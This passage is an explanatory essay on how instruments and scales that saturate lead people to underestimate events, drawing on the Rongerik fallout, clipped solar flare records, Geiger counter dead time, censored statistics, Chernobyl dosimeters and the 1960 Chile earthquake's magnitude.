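# Instrument and scale saturation as a cause of early underestimation

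## What saturation does to a measurement

A measurement saturates when it stops rising, or barely rises, as the thing measured grows. Every instrument, scale and test has a ceiling, the highest value it can report, and an event beyond the ceiling produces a reading at or near it. People who act on such a reading may mistake a lower bound for the actual value. They have done so, or come close to doing so, with radiation dosimeters, the first magnitude estimates for great earthquakes, and tests of what AI models can do.

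In 1954, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station and an ionosphere station on Rongerik, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. On the morning of 1 March, the United States exploded the hydrogen bomb Bravo at Bikini, about 130 nautical miles away. An automatic gamma-ray monitor on Rongerik, with a range of 0.01 to 100 milliroentgens per hour (mR/h), began to register fallout at 13:18. The roentgen (R) is a unit of radiation exposure, and about 500 R within a few hours is often fatal. The US defence history *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013) reports that the pen went off the top of the chart at 14:50 and that the detachment radioed a message amounting to "over 100".

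The monitor's supervisor, aboard the command ship, guessed that the instrument had run off its scale. But a failed Geiger tube could also send the pen to the top, and breakdowns had already partly disabled most of these monitors. An aircraft tracking the cloud had also found no contamination when the staff believed the aircraft was near Rongerik, but it had changed its search pattern and never passed the atoll. The command then treated the top of the scale, 100 mR/h, as the actual rate. Fallout that began at that rate seven hours after the explosion would give a lifetime dose below the task force's limit of 3,900 mR, so there seemed to be time to wait for more reports.

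A second message that evening gave the reading as "100 plus" and added that the pen was off the chart. An Air Force memorandum of April 1954, *Evacuation of Rongerik After Shot BRAVO, Operation CASTLE*, recounts that officers at Eniwetok could not find the supervisor to ask what "100 plus" meant. A colonel told them that the instrument stopped at 100 mR/h, and they sent out an officer with portable meters. He landed at 11:30 the next morning and measured 1,800 mR/h at waist height outdoors and 3,200 mR/h an inch above the ground, after the fallout had been decaying for a day. All 28 men left that afternoon. Their estimated dose was 78 R, roughly thirty times what a steady 100 mR/h would have given them over the same hours.

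The ceiling explains only part of the delay. The command ordered two survey flights that evening, but the orders sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours. Even on the morning of 2 March, a radiation-safety officer estimated from the contamination on the ships that Rongerik was at about 300 mR/h and advised against evacuation. Still, a monitor with a range up to 10 R/h would probably have settled the question on the first afternoon.

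### Four ways for a reading to stop short

The Rongerik case was one of instrument saturation, meaning saturation in the device itself. The term covers two faults that need different remedies. In one, the display or recording electronics run out of range while the sensor still works. In the other, the sensor can no longer follow what it measures.

Solar flares can exceed the range of the digital readout that records them. Physicists grade a flare by its peak X-ray flux, as recorded by the American GOES weather satellites. X1 stands for 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre and X10 for ten times that. On 4 November 2003, the recorded flux of one flare rose to X18.4 and stayed there for more than thirteen minutes because the readout had reached its maximum value. Engineers call this flattening clipping. Hudson, Cliver and colleagues (2023), in *The greatest GOES soft X-ray flares*, consider "saturation"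 a misnomer here because they have no reason to think that the sensor stopped responding in proportion to the X-rays.

The curve on either side of the flat stretch is still good data, so it can be used to estimate the missing peak. Hudson and colleagues extended the rising line and the falling line until they met. To test the method, they took ten large flares with a complete or nearly complete record, cut each off at about half its height, and tried to recover the peak. Their estimates ranged from 78% to 109% of the true value, with a median of 92%, so they tended to be low. For the 2003 flare, they averaged the results of this method and a curve-fitting one to get X30 on the scale then in use, or X43 after a later recalibration.

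Thomson, Rodger and Dowden (2004), in *Ionosphere gives size of greatest solar flare*, found a higher value by using the Earth's upper atmosphere as a second X-ray detector, one that does not saturate. Their estimate was X45, give or take 5, on the old scale. It is close to the recalibrated X43 only by coincidence, because the two figures are on different scales. On the same scale, they differ by half. NASA's *X-whatever Flare!* records that guesses in the days after the flare ranged from above X20 to X50, before the official estimate of X28.

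Scale saturation occurs in the calculation. The sensors work and the records are complete, but the computed quantity stops growing even as the thing being measured increases. Older earthquake magnitude scales saturate because they depend on waves too short to reflect the whole of a great earthquake. Test scores also saturate as they near 100%. This kind of saturation is harder to notice than a pen at the edge of its chart, because the input data are sound and the result looks like any other number.

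The instrument may also break before the peak arrives. If a hurricane tears an anemometer from its mast, the highest recorded gust is only the highest before the anemometer came off. The full record shows a gap after that point, which a table of maximum gusts leaves out.

### Dead time, and counters that read low in strong fields

An overloaded sensor can read lower as the signal grows, rather than sticking at its maximum. Some radiation counters do this in strong fields because of dead time, the short interval after each count when the detector cannot register another.

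Patil (2010), in *Dead time and count loss determination for radiation detection systems*, describes the cause of dead time in a Geiger tube, a gas-filled tube with a charged wire along its axis. Radiation knocks electrons loose from the gas, and they rush to the wire and set off an avalanche that spreads along its whole length. The wire collects the electrons within a few microseconds, but the positive ions left behind drift away slowly. While they linger, they distort the electric field so much that no new pulse can form. This dead time typically lasts hundreds of microseconds.

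Physicists use two idealised models of how a particle arriving during the dead time affects the counter. In both, n is the true rate of particles, m is the rate the counter registers, and τ is the dead time.

In a non-paralyzable counter the late arrival has no effect. The counter registers m particles a second and is dead for τ after each, so it is dead for a fraction mτ of the time and live for 1 − mτ. It registers only what arrives while it is live, which gives m = n(1 − mτ), or

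m = n / (1 + nτ).

As n grows, m levels off at 1/τ.

In a paralyzable counter the late arrival goes uncounted and also starts the dead time over again. A particle then registers only if a silence of at least τ came before it. When particles arrive at random, the chance of such a silence is exp(−nτ), as *Multiple hits in wire chambers and other particle detectors* (2007) derives, and therefore

m = n · exp(−nτ).

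This curve rises to a peak at n = 1/τ and then falls towards zero. With τ at 100 microseconds, the two counters behave as follows (all rates per second):

| True rate n | Non-paralyzable counter | Paralyzable counter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 337 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 5 |

In weak fields the two counters give nearly identical readings. At 50,000 particles a second the non-paralyzable counter reads close to its ceiling of 10,000, which should make an operator suspicious. The paralyzable counter shows about 337. It would show the same in a field of 349 particles a second, so a reader with no other information would take the field to be about 140 times weaker than it is. The reading is too low to be a useful lower bound, and nothing about it shows that the counter has passed a ceiling.

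Real counters lie between the two models. Patil describes a generalised model in which each event that arrives during the dead time has a probability θ of restarting it, with θ = 0 for the non-paralyzable counter and θ = 1 for the paralyzable one. For any θ above zero, the reading starts to fall once the field is strong enough, and the smaller θ is, the stronger the field has to be.

An operator who knows τ can correct a non-paralyzable reading with n = m/(1 − mτ), but the correction becomes very sensitive to errors in τ near the ceiling. *Phenomenology of Rate-Related Nonlinear Effects in Nuclear Spectroscopy* (2014) shows that a small error in τ produces an error n² times as large in the calculated true rate. If τ is off by one microsecond in the example above, the corrected rate is wrong by 0.1% at 1,000 particles a second and by 5% at 50,000. A formula alone can't correct a paralyzable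 counter, because each reading below the peak fits two different radiation fields, so the operator needs an extra signal to tell them apart. Bell Telephone Laboratories' patent *Geiger-mueller radiation detector* addresses the risk that an overloaded Geiger counter may read low by adding circuits that give a visible and audible warning of overload.

### Censored readings

An off-scale reading shows only that the true value is at least as high as the ceiling. Statisticians call such a reading censored and have standard ways of handling it. The usual mistake is to treat the ceiling as the true value.

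Suppose five events have true sizes of 2, 6, 30, 400 and 2,000, and the instrument has a ceiling of 10. The readings are 2, 6, 10, 10 and 10. Their average is 7.6, while the true average is 487.6. The average reading can never exceed 10, however large the events are. Discarding the three off-scale readings as unreliable makes the underestimate worse, because the other two average 4.

The correct treatment keeps the off-scale readings and uses exactly what they establish. Maximum likelihood, the common method, picks the distribution under which the observed data would have been most probable. An exact reading x enters the calculation as f(x), the probability density at x. A censored reading enters as S(C), the probability that a value exceeds the ceiling C. University of Toronto lecture slides give the general formula, in which a mark on each data point (1 for exact, 0 for censored) decides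 which of the two terms applies. For the five readings above the likelihood is

L = f(2) × f(6) × S(10)³.

The estimate depends on the family of distributions that f and S belong to. The exponential distribution, whose tail thins out quickly, has f(x) = exp(−x/μ)/μ and S(C) = exp(−C/μ), where μ is the mean. The likelihood is greatest when μ equals the sum of all the readings divided by the number of exact ones, which is 38/2, or 19. In a similar example on the statistics blog statsandstuff, with 75 exact lifetimes and 25 censored at two years, treating the limit as the actual value also underestimates the mean.

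So the proper method raises the estimate from 7.6 to 19, still far below 487.6. A Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out much more slowly, has an infinite mean when fitted to the same five readings by the same method. Both calculations treat the censored points correctly. Five readings are very few, but more data under the same ceiling would help only to a limited extent, because it would include no exact readings above 10 to show which curve is right there.

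### How far above the ceiling

The expected true value behind an off-scale reading depends on the tail of the distribution, and this dependence can be stated exactly.

If true values follow an exponential distribution with mean m, those above an instrument's ceiling C average C + m. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) notes that this follows from the distribution's memoryless property. Whatever level a value has already passed, the expected remainder is the same. With a mean of 5, an off-scale reading represents a true value of 15 on average if the instrument stops at 10, and 105 if it stops at 100. The average error is 5 in both cases, so raising the ceiling soon makes it negligible relative to the true value.

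In the tail of a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls as x to the power −α. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the expected value above a threshold as α/(α − 1) times the threshold. For α = 1.2, the expected true value behind an off-scale reading is therefore six times the instrument's ceiling, or 60 if the instrument stops at 10 and 600 if it stops at 100. Raising the ceiling makes off-scale readings rarer, but those that remain still understate the true value by the same factor on average.

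The factor is also very sensitive to the exponent. It is 2 for α = 2, 3 for α = 1.5 and 11 for α = 1.1. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) notes that the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below. It also warns that it is fundamentally difficult to establish from data whether a mean is finite, even when no ceiling has removed the largest values.

The average of 6C is well above the typical off-scale event because a few enormous events raise it. With α = 1.2, half of all off-scale events lie below about 1.8C, and about 6% lie above 10C. Treating the ceiling as the true value therefore often gives an error of less than a factor of two, which may be why people keep doing it.

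It isn't safe to assume the heaviest tail that fits the smaller events, either. Hudson and colleagues found that between classes M1 and X3 (M1 is a tenth of X1), the number of solar flares above a given size falls as a power law with an exponent of about 0.97, which would make the mean infinite if it held for all larger flares. Extending this power law gives 64 flares above X10 and 22 above X30 in the satellite record, on the recalibrated scale, but they counted 37 and 4. Twelve of the largest flares had clipped readings, so the shape of the far tail depends partly on the reconstructed peaks of those flares.

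### Losing the mark

A censored reading still provides a good deal of information if it is marked as censored. In the example of five events, three readings marked "over 10" show that the median is above 10 and that the average cannot be calculated from the readings. Without the marks, the median appears to be exactly 10.

Reliability engineers keep the mark as a matter of routine. NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, from the handbook of the American standards institute, takes 20 units on test. Ten failed, at times from 54 to 386 hours, and ten were still running when the test ended at 500. The data table has a separate column for whether each time is censored. Without that column the average life comes to 389 hours. With it, and on the simple assumption of an exponential distribution, the estimate is 777 hours. (NIST itself fits a more flexible curve.)

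A saturated reading misleads people when someone passes on the number without saying that it is only a lower bound. At Chernobyl in 1986, a dosimeter's limit of 3.6 roentgens per hour went up the chain of command as the radiation level. In the Rongerik case, both messages included "over" or "plus", but the people who received them didn't take it into account.

Saturation errors can remain in an archive for decades. During June 1991 five flares drove the same GOES satellite to its limit of about X11.6, and the official list gives all five as X12. Hudson and colleagues' straight-line estimates, on the same old scale, put one at about X12 and the other four between X20 and X25. These errors made little difference for some purposes. Two earlier forecasts of the largest flare to expect in a thousand years used the uncorrected list and gave X100 and X144, compared with X110 when the clipped flares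 were restored. But entries for individual flares could be too low by as much as a factor of two, with nothing in the list to indicate the error.

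## Chernobyl, 1986: dosimeters that stopped at 3.6 roentgens per hour

At about 01:24 on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the reactor in Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine. *Historical review of nuclear disasters during the process of nuclear development program* (Imanaka, 2013) describes how the explosion threw much of the core's fuel and graphite out around the building. Most of the dosimeters available to the staff that night could read no higher than 1,000 microroentgens per second, or 3.6 roentgens per hour. Later that day, when his staff had been trying for hours to pump cooling water into the destroyed reactor, the plant's director reported this figure as the highest radiation level beside the wreck.

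Two former employees of the plant wrote detailed accounts of that night, though neither was there when the reactor exploded. Medvedev (1989), a nuclear engineer who went back to Chernobyl soon after the accident, combined survivors' statements in *Chernobyl Notebook* with dialogue he reconstructed, and even gave the thoughts of men who had died. He dated the notebook May 1987, two months before the trial of the director and two of his engineers, so the dialogue doesn't rest on evidence given in court. Karpan, who wrote *First days of the Chernobyl accident. Private experience*, was a physicist in the plant's nuclear safety department. He reached the site a little after seven that morning and measured radiation there himself, but he learned about the events of the night from others, and he openly defends the operators' competence.

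### What the dosimetrists carried

Nikolai Gorbachenko, the dosimetrist on duty, monitored Units 3 and 4 from a single panel. In a statement that Medvedev prints, he recalled that the Unit 4 part of the panel went dead and every instrument on the Unit 3 part went off scale. His portable radiometer, which read up to 1,000 µR/s, also went off scale, both in his room and in the corridor outside. A second instrument, with a scale up to 1,000 roentgens, burned out when he switched it on.

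There was probably a third instrument. Gorbachenko's statement does not mention one, but Viktor Smagin, who came in to lead the next shift in Unit 4, remembered hearing of a radiometer in a locker that the explosion had blocked. In Medvedev's reconstructed dialogue, Gorbachenko says that its scale went to 10,000 roentgens and that Krasnozhon, the deputy head of radiation safety, had the key. Smagin's memory makes the locker credible, but the dialogue is the only source for the radiometer's range.

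Gorbachenko took his small radiometer up through the reactor building, first to survey it and then to look for a missing colleague. The needle stayed at the top of the scale wherever he went. His assistant Pshenichnikov got the same result with a similar instrument when the firemen asked what was making them ill. An instrument stuck at its maximum understates the danger and cannot show where the radiation is stronger, so neither man could tell a corridor at 5 R/h from one at 500.

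The dosimetrists still had to decide how long people could work. Gorbachenko guessed about 4 R/h and concluded that five hours would be acceptable. Krasnozhon, who took over from him, gave everyone the same five hours, on an allowance of 25 rem. (For gamma rays, a rem is roughly equal to a roentgen.) At 3.6 R/h it would take seven hours to reach 25 R, so five hours implies a rate of 5 R/h. The dosimetrists knew the true rate was above the ceiling and added a margin of about 40%.

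The margin was much too small. In the table below, the two measured rates come from Karpan's survey later that morning. Medvedev gives the estimates for the pipe room and the roofs. The last row is a common estimate for the worst places, though Medvedev gives a higher one, 30,000 R/h, for the mouth of the open reactor.

| Place | Rate (R/h) | Multiple of the ceiling | Time to reach 25 R |
|---|---|---|---|
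| Ceiling of the dosimeters | 3.6 | 1 | 7 hours |
| Outdoors, 35–40 m from the reactor (measured) | up to 50 | 14 | 30 minutes |
| Turbine hall, close to turbine 8 (measured) | up to 200 | 56 | 7.5 minutes |
| Flooded pipe room (estimate) | about 1,000 | 280 | 90 seconds |
| Roofs (estimate) | 2,000–15,000 | 560–4,200 | 6 to 45 seconds |
| Worst places (estimate) | over 20,000 | over 5,600 | under 5 seconds |

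### How "off scale" became "up to 1,000"

Gorbachenko said he told the shift chief, Aleksandr Akimov, that the instrument was off scale everywhere at 1,000 µR/s, and gave him a guess of about 4 R/h. Having that number made the off-scale warning easy for Akimov to ignore.

The director, Viktor Bryukhanov, came to the Unit 4 control room at 02:30. In Medvedev's reconstruction, he asked about the radiation, and Akimov replied that Gorbachenko's radiometer showed 1,000 µR/s, without mentioning that it was off scale. Bryukhanov said this was not much and asked whether he could tell Moscow that the reactor was intact, and Akimov said yes. Medvedev puts the control room itself at 3 to 5 R/h, so the reading was roughly right for where they stood, but they took it as the level for the whole unit.

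If the dialogue is accurate, Akimov dropped the "at least" from "at least 3.6" when he answered, but no recording exists to confirm it. The written evidence is firmer. *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (Bryukhanov, 1986), a secret report that the plant's director signed later that day, gave the level next to the accident as "up to 1000" µR/s, although the dosimetrists had established 1,000 as a minimum. The report also gives levels for Pripyat, the plant workers' city a few kilometres away, of 4 to 14 µR/s at 03:00 and 2 to 4 at 07:00. It doesn't distinguish these measurements, which were well within the instruments' range, from the off-scale one.

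Bryukhanov had reported the accident by telephone earlier, at 03:00, when he called Vladimir Maryin, who oversaw nuclear power for the Communist Party's Central Committee, at his home in Moscow. Maryin's wife recalled him telling her after the call that there had been a horrible accident but the reactor was intact. He then called his superiors, who, she said, passed the message on to Gorbachev. At 04:00 an order came back to keep the reactor cooled. Medvedev adds that the plant later told Moscow and Kiev by telephone that radiation was within normal limits. Even a true 3.6 R/h would not have justified that claim, since a person exposed to it would reach the emergency allowance of 25 R within a working day.

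Reports kept giving this figure after the shortage of instruments had ended. *Untitled notice on levels of radiation in Chernobyl NPP and steps taken* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986), from the files of the Ukrainian security service, again puts the level at Units 3 and 4 at up to 1,000 µR/s as of 08:00 on 27 April. *Report on Radiation Situation* (Produnov and Yeremin, 1986) gives the same maximum for the disaster zone as of 1 May. A few lines later, it says that the level above the reactor fell from 300 to 200 R/h during 30 April. A level of 200 R/h is 56 times 1,000 µR/s, and the report makes no attempt to reconcile the two. Somebody was probably copying the old number from one report to the next.

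Other reports from the same days gave widely differing figures. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notice of Emergency Incident* gives 100 R/h for the area of the reactor. Aksenov (1986), in *Notice of Emergency Incident*, gave a helicopter reading of 200 µR/s, or 0.72 R/h, from 180 metres above the reactor on 30 April. Produnov and Yeremin give 200 R/h above the reactor that day, so someone most likely attached the wrong unit to the right number. That error would make the level look 278 times lower than it was, and would be unrelated to the range of any instrument.

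### Readings from better instruments

Serafim Vorobyov, the plant's civil defence chief, had a radiometer that could read up to 250 R/h. He carried it along the galleries to the turbine hall and the rubble, and it went off scale at several places. This gave another lower bound, almost 70 times as high as the dosimetrists' 3.6 R/h. Medvedev calls him Solovyev and notes that he has changed the name, but the text reposted as Military Review's *Chernobyl notebook. Part 4* identifies him.

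According to Medvedev, when Vorobyov reported his reading, Bryukhanov told him that his instrument was broken, that no such fields could exist, and that he should repair it or throw it away. Vorobyov insisted that the instrument was working.

Bryukhanov's reaction shows why omitting the words "off scale" mattered. A field of 1,000 R/h would leave one needle stuck at 3.6 R/h and another at 250 R/h, so the two readings are compatible. They conflict only if one takes 3.6 R/h as a measurement. Then a whole set of radiometers seems to confirm that value, one instrument reads 70 times higher, and a fault in that instrument looks like the natural explanation. At least one radiometer did fail that night.

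Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test that preceded the explosion, walked around the outside of the building with a dosimetrist whose low-range radiometer was off scale the whole way. According to Medvedev, Dyatlov cursed the man for carrying useless equipment and did not treat the off-scale reading as a reason to leave.

The sources disagree on when Vorobyov made his measurements. Medvedev places him at the unit by about 03:00, but Karpan quotes Vorobyov as saying that the telephone operator called him at two minutes before five. A translator's error for "five minutes to two" would reconcile the accounts, though that is a guess. The timing determines whether Bryukhanov could have known of the high reading when he first called Moscow. It does not matter for the written report, which mentions events at 08:00, because Vorobyov had been to the plant by then in both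 accounts.

Later in the morning Karpan borrowed a DP-5, a military radiation meter, from Vorobyov. It may have been the one Bryukhanov had wanted thrown out. At 35 to 40 metres from the reactor he found no more than 50 R/h. In the turbine hall he measured 50 to 70 R/h between turbines 7 and 8, and up to 200 R/h close to turbine 8. The standard DP-5 stops at 200 R/h, so the meter may have been at its limit there.

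From 16:00, Karpan and a colleague drove around the site in an armoured carrier every two hours and measured radiation at five fixed points. Opposite the north wall of Unit 4, the rate had been about 20 R/h in the morning and at midday, and it was 200 R/h around midnight. After each round they reported to Bryukhanov and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and those two telephoned the government commission in Pripyat. If Karpan is right, the authorities had readings far above 3.6 R/h for most of a day before the notice of 27 April repeated "up to 1000".

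The helicopter crews who dropped sand and other material on the reactor had dosimeters that read up to 500 R/h, but even these went off scale in the first days, according to Colonel Anatoli Kushnin, who was responsible for the crews' radiation safety. His account appears in *Explosion*, a chapter of eyewitness testimony. In the same chapter, the physicist Evgenii Velikhov describes a steady reading that could have suggested a saturated instrument but was real. As his helicopter descended beside the plant's ventilation stack, he expected the reading to change with his distance from a source on the ground. It stayed constant because the whole stack was contaminated.

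### Doses recovered from blood

The patients' blood reflected the total dose each person had received, whereas a dosimeter like Gorbachenko's showed only the dose rate at one moment and could not read above 3.6 R/h. *Acute radiation effects in victims of the Chernobyl accident* (Guskova, Barabanova and colleagues, 1988), an appendix to a report by the United Nations radiation committee UNSCEAR, explains how doctors in Moscow used the evidence from blood.

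Radiation breaks the chromosomes in lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and the broken ends sometimes rejoin wrongly. One result is a dicentric, a chromosome with two centromeres where a normal one has a single centromere. Dicentrics are easy to recognise under a microscope, so doctors can culture a blood sample and count them. With y as the number of dicentrics per 100 cells and D as the average dose to the body in grays (Gy), the relation is

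y = 8.36D + 5.70D².

One gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue, or roughly 100 R of gamma rays. The squared term is there because a dicentric needs two breaks, and as the dose grows it becomes more likely that two separate particles will cause them. The coefficients came from leukaemia patients in remission whose doctors had irradiated the whole body with gamma rays. Solving for the dose gives

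D = (−8.36 + √(8.36² + 4 × 5.70 × y)) / (2 × 5.70).

If a technician finds 100 dicentrics in 100 cells, the square root is 48.48 and D is 40.12/11.4, or about 3.5 Gy. Putting 3.5 back into the first formula gives 29 dicentrics from the linear term and 70 from the squared one. Guskova and colleagues give uncertainties of ±2.24 and ±0.56 for the coefficients, and moving both to the ends of those ranges gives doses between 3.2 and 3.9 Gy. Over this range, each additional gray produces more dicentrics than the last, which is the opposite of how a saturating instrument responds.

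The doctors relied even more on the number of lymphocytes left in the blood, which falls as the dose rises. This measure has a limit, because a count cannot drop below zero. For the worst cases, they also considered how soon symptoms began, such as vomiting within half an hour. The methods did not agree perfectly. For one patient, lymphocyte counts gave 2.4 Gy and dicentrics gave 3.3 Gy, while later changes in the count of neutrophils, another type of white cell, almost matched the curve for 3.0 Gy. For three patients who died, the doctors checked the estimates against measurements on clothing fabric and tooth enamel, and the results agreed within 20%.

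Of the 115 people with radiation sickness in the Moscow group, 31 had the mildest grade (1 to 2 Gy), 43 the second (2 to 4 Gy), 21 the third (4 to 6 Gy) and 20 the most severe (6 Gy or more). If the true rate had been 3.6 R/h, five hours of exposure would have given 18 R, or about 0.18 Gy. The mildest grade starts at more than five times that dose, and the most severe at more than thirty times.

The doses workers received can also be used to check the estimates of field strength. Medvedev gives 500 to 15,000 R/h for the ground level of the turbine hall. He also reports that four men who worked in the hall until about 05:00 absorbed 350 R each and survived, while four others received 1,000 R or more and died. Over the three and a half hours since the explosion, these doses average about 100 R/h for the first group and at least 280 R/h for the second. Both averages are below Medvedev's range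 and fairly close to what Karpan measured. The fields were patchy, and Medvedev says the four who died had been near a piece of fuel they didn't know about. But for most of the men's time there, the radiation level was probably tens of times what the dosimeters showed.

Medvedev's figures for the roofs have the same problem. The firemen Ivan Shavrei and Vladimir Prishchepa stayed on top of the turbine hall until about five in the morning, and both lived to describe it. At 2,000 R/h, they would have received 6,000 R in three hours, about twelve times a dose that is often fatal. His estimates may be right for spots next to fragments of the core, but they can't be right for the whole turbine hall roof.

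The gap between the 3.6 R/h reading and the actual dose rate was smaller further from the reactor. *Explosion* includes an interview with Irmolenko, a young fireman who waited with his brigade about 100 metres from the reactor building from 04:00 until 16:00, and for several hours the next day. Nobody gave them any advice about radiation. Doctors later diagnosed him with the mildest grade of radiation sickness, which corresponds to a dose of 100 to 200 R. Over some 16 hours, that is an average of 6 to 12 R/h, or two to three times the reading. Medvedev reports that Smagin took 280 R in about 20 minutes while opening valves in a flooded pipe room. If he received the whole dose there, the rate was about 840 R/h, more than 200 times the reading.

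### How much the ceiling explains

The managers believed that the reactor was intact before they had the low readings, which then helped them to keep believing it. In Medvedev's account, Dyatlov decided within moments of the blast that an emergency water tank had exploded. Akimov sent two trainees to lower the control rods by hand, and they came back and reported that the reactor hall was open to the sky and the reactor was burning. Dyatlov told them they had misunderstood what they saw. When Valery Perevozchenko, the head of the reactor shift, said that the reactor was destroyed and that everyone should leave, Akimov told him he was confused. People who rejected eyewitness reports might well have rejected a reading from a good dosimeter too, as Bryukhanov did.

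The graphite lying outdoors was the plainest evidence that the core had broken open, because in this type of reactor graphite blocks surround the fuel. Smagin recalled taking Mikhail Lyutov, the deputy chief engineer for science, to a window in daylight and pointing out the blocks on the asphalt, including the holes where the fuel channels had been. Lyutov kept asking whether it was really graphite. The inspectors who flew over the plant that afternoon saw graphite all over the ground and the nearby roofs. The evidence for graphite inside the turbine hall is weaker. Medvedev describes glowing blocks on the floor, but Karpan found only soot and rubble there a few hours later.

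Better evidence kept arriving but changed little. At 10:00 Anatoly Sitnikov, an experienced physicist whom Fomin had sent to inspect the reactor, reported that he thought it was destroyed. He had looked into it from a neighbouring roof and received a fatal dose. Around noon the plant's spectrometry laboratory found particles of nuclear fuel in every sample taken from the ground. Karpan calculated that six hours after the explosion air alone could cool the remaining fuel, so pumping in water was pointless. By his figures, the plant still pumped in 10,000 cubic metres that day.

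The sources seem to conflict most sharply over Akimov. Medvedev has him insisting for hours that the reactor was intact. Karpan writes that Akimov was the first to understand what had happened and that at 03:40 he reported a "general radiological accident", the highest category. Both accounts could be partly true, since Akimov could have declared the highest category of accident while still believing the reactor was intact. Even in Medvedev's version, he tells Bryukhanov that there has been a serious radiation accident but that he thinks the reactor has survived. His actions fit Medvedev's account better, because he stayed in the unit into the morning, opening valves by hand to let water through to the reactor, but he may have been following orders he no longer believed in. He died of radiation exposure, and neither Medvedev nor Karpan heard him speak that night.

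The instruments' ceiling made almost no difference to the people of Pripyat. Karpan points out that the plant's own reports gave 4 to 15 µR/s in the city, or 14 to 54 milliroentgens per hour (mR/h), when the rules required officials to inform the population above 0.05 mR/h. The instruments could measure these levels, which were hundreds of times the threshold. Nobody warned the residents that day, and the evacuation began only at 14:00 on 27 April. Medvedev writes that Bryukhanov asked permission to evacuate and that Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier in charge of the government commission, told him not to cause a panic. The notice of 27 April in the Wilson Center Digital Archive records measures to stop the spread of information and "panicky rumors". *Political Fallout* (2017) finds that the civil defence organisation urged officials to inform people and move them out quickly, while the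 Communist Party and the KGB had other fears.

Saturation explains even less of what officials told the public. Karpan reports that at a press conference in Moscow on 6 May, Shcherbina and two senior officials from the state weather service put the radiation level around Unit 4 at about 15 mR/h. A dosimeter stuck at its ceiling of 3.6 R/h can't have produced that figure, which is 240 times lower.

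The ceiling probably did the most harm in decisions about how long to work. A man who followed the five-hour rule in a field of 100 R/h would receive 500 R, and he had no sensible basis for choosing a shorter time, because the needle looked the same at 4 R/h as at 4,000. Still, the dosimetrists could have drawn a different conclusion from the same reading. When Smagin came on shift, he found Krasnozhon and Samoylenko, the chief of the night's dosimetrists, swearing at each other because Samoylenko said the radiation was immense and Krasnozhon said people could work for five hours.

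## Chile, 1960: why earthquake magnitude scales stop rising

On 22 May 1960 a fault about 800 km long slipped beneath the coast of southern Chile, in the largest earthquake that instruments have recorded. It rated 8.3 on the surface-wave scale, which seismologists used for large, distant earthquakes. This was only slightly above the 8¼ given to the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. *The energy release in great earthquakes* (Kanamori, 1977) introduced a magnitude based on seismic moment, the physical size of an earthquake, and gave Chile a 9.5. *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979) put San Francisco at 7.7. The Chile earthquake's seismic moment was about 600 times that of San Francisco.

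The magnitude of 8.3 calculated for the 1960 Chile earthquake was too low because the scale saturated. Some distant seismographs recorded even the short waves without running off scale, and the arithmetic was correct.

### What the older scales measure

Charles Richter introduced earthquake magnitude in 1935. As Okal, in *Energy and Magnitude*, explains, it was the logarithm of the amplitude that a particular kind of seismograph would record 100 km from the earthquake. Later scales kept the same recipe. A seismologist measures the amplitude A of one kind of wave at a set period (the time one full swing takes), and calculates

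M = log₁₀ A + a correction for distance.

Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in wave amplitude. Body-wave magnitude, mb, uses P waves with a period of about 1 second, which are fast compressional waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Richter's original local magnitude, ML, also depends on waves with periods near 1 second. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, uses slower waves that travel along the surface and have a period of about 20 seconds.

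The formula has no upper limit, because a logarithm can grow forever, but Hanks and Kanamori found that reported values stopped at about 7 for mb and ML and about 8.3 for Ms. These ceilings are not sharp. When Abe and Kanamori recalculated Ms for 30 great earthquakes in *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977*, Chile had the highest value, 8.5.

### Why the amplitude stops keeping up

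An earthquake starts at one point, and the break then spreads along the fault. Kanamori and Cipar estimated in *Focal process of the great Chilean earthquake May 22, 1960* that the Chilean rupture ran for 800 km at 3.5 km per second, which takes nearly four minutes. A wave with a much longer period than that hardly changes while the fault is breaking, so waves from all parts of the fault arrive nearly in step and add up. A 20-second wave completes more than eleven cycles in that time, so crests from one stretch of the fault meet troughs from another and most of the motion cancels.

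A spectrum, which gives the strength of the waves at each frequency f (one divided by the period), shows the effect. Below a corner frequency f_c, roughly one divided by the duration of the rupture, the spectrum is flat, and its height is proportional to the seismic moment M₀. Above the corner it falls, in one widely used model as 1/f². The amplitude at a frequency above the corner is then

A ∝ M₀ × (f_c / f)².

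Larger earthquakes last longer, so their corner frequency is lower. Aki (1967), in *Scaling Law of Seismic Spectrum*, calculated how much lower by assuming that large earthquakes are scaled-up copies of small ones. Under this assumption, a fault that is twice as long is also twice as wide and slips twice as far. Moment is proportional to the product of length, width and slip, so it grows as the cube of the length L, while duration grows only as L. The corner frequency is therefore proportional to 1/L, or M₀^(−1/3). Kanamori and Anderson (1975), in *Theoretical Basis of Some Empirical Relations in Seismology*, found that real earthquakes fit this assumption well. Their fault area grows as about M₀^(2/3), as expected if area grows as L² and moment as L³.

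Putting this corner frequency into the formula, with f fixed, gives

A ∝ M₀ × M₀^(−2/3) = M₀^(1/3).

An earthquake with 1,000 times the moment produces only ten times the amplitude. This adds one unit to its measured magnitude, half the true increase of two units on the moment magnitude scale.

Making it stop altogether takes a steeper spectrum. Geller (1977), in *Part I. Earthquake Source Models, Magnitudes and Scaling Relations*, modelled the fault as a rectangle with three sources of delay: the time the rupture takes to run along the fault, the time each point takes to finish slipping, and the differences in arrival time across the fault's width. Each delay grows in proportion to L. It has little effect on waves with much longer periods, but it weakens shorter ones by a factor proportional to 1/(fL). If k of the three delays are long enough to matter at the chosen period, the amplitude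 grows as

A ∝ M₀ / L^k ∝ M₀^(1 − k/3).

When all three apply, the exponent is zero. A larger fault sends out more 20-second waves, but the extra cancellation exactly offsets the increase. The table gives the stages for Ms, with the limits from Geller's model.

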